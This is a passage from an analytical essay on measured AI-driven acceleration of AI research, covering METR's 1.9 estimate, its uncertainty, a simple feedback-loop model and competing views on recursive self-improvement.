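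The 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. This fits the narrow kind of acceleration better than the broad kind.

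METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the recent acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. An earlier acceleration needed no feedback loop. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures after 2023, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was still too early to tell whether an AI-driven acceleration had begun.

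Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the confidential version of that report Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, thought it more likely too high than too low, and still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. So the two organisations disagree less about the data than their headlines suggest, and the difference between 1.9 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

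Successive estimates have risen, though. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the blog thezvi. The technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 then put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the one on Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

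Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, and promises the company's own analysis within weeks. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes public evidence on automated AI research in general as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

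### What a doubled pace implies for k

With steady outside inputs, the pace settles at 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.5 is enough to double it. A settled pace of 1.9 corresponds to a k of about 0.47. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which gives a pace of 1.72 and a k of about 0.42. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the pace gives k values from 0.09 to 0.66. These values count gains in doublings, because a point on the index stands for a fixed proportional gain in computing or efficiency. The estimate of 0.56 by Cunningham and colleagues falls within that range of k, although it is based on quite different data.

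This calculation assumes the loop has settled, but it may have only just begun. The table shows how the pace would change from a starting value of 1 for three values of k.

| k | After one round | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 | no limit |

A pace of 1.9 could mean a weak loop that has nearly levelled off or a strong one after its first round. Fermi faced the same ambiguity each time his team moved the rod, and he resolved it by watching whether the trace flattened. For AI, the next few measurements of the pace will be more informative than the current one, if METR or someone else can keep making them. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about bottlenecks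 several times during the assessment.

The current pace and the next few measurements won't directly show whether the loop sustains itself, because inputs from outside the loop, such as staff and chips, keep growing. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, and the 250-fold rise in internal use of Claude required chips as well as better models. METR's 80% figure doesn't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of running much more of it.

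### Reasons to expect less, and the missing breakthrough

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an explosion. That would put k between 0.1 and 0.2 today, and the settled speed-up between 1.1 and 1.25 times. METR's central estimate, published two months later, is hard to reconcile with so weak a loop unless AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR believes. METR's lowest estimate would fit Naam's figure well.

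Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues that as models and the organisations around them become more complicated, less of each improvement carries over to the next system. In Burtsev's model, such losses would lower χ, the fraction of the boost that gets through. With made-up numbers, if R starts at 1.2 and χ falls by a tenth each round, R drops to 1.08 and then to 0.97, so the loop stops sustaining itself even though the AI is just as helpful. The review queue at Anthropic and the discovery that failed to transfer to full-size models are losses of this kind. The faster pace means that these losses have not yet outweighed the gains, but we can't tell from it whether they are growing.

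Others expect modest effects because human researchers may already find most of what there is to find. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory run by people makes its computing about four times as effective each year. Automated research might raise that to 4.8 times, eight times or, in a case the essay considers unlikely, forty times. Measured in doublings per year, those rates are only about 1.1, 1.5 and 2.7 times the original pace. If capability moved in step with efficiency, METR's 1.9 would already exceed the 1.5 of the eightfold case.

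In 2013, Yudkowsky predicted that slow, steady self-improvement would occupy only a narrow region between stalling and breaking through. AI has now contributed substantially to its own development for well over a year, and progress has neither stalled nor broken through. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because Yudkowsky was describing a mind that improves without outside help, and these systems have had a great deal of help. The region could also still be narrow if k is rising, even though progress has spent a year or two inside it. The record is stronger evidence against the idea that an AI takes off once it can rewrite its own code. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, and the company's progress has so far roughly doubled in speed.
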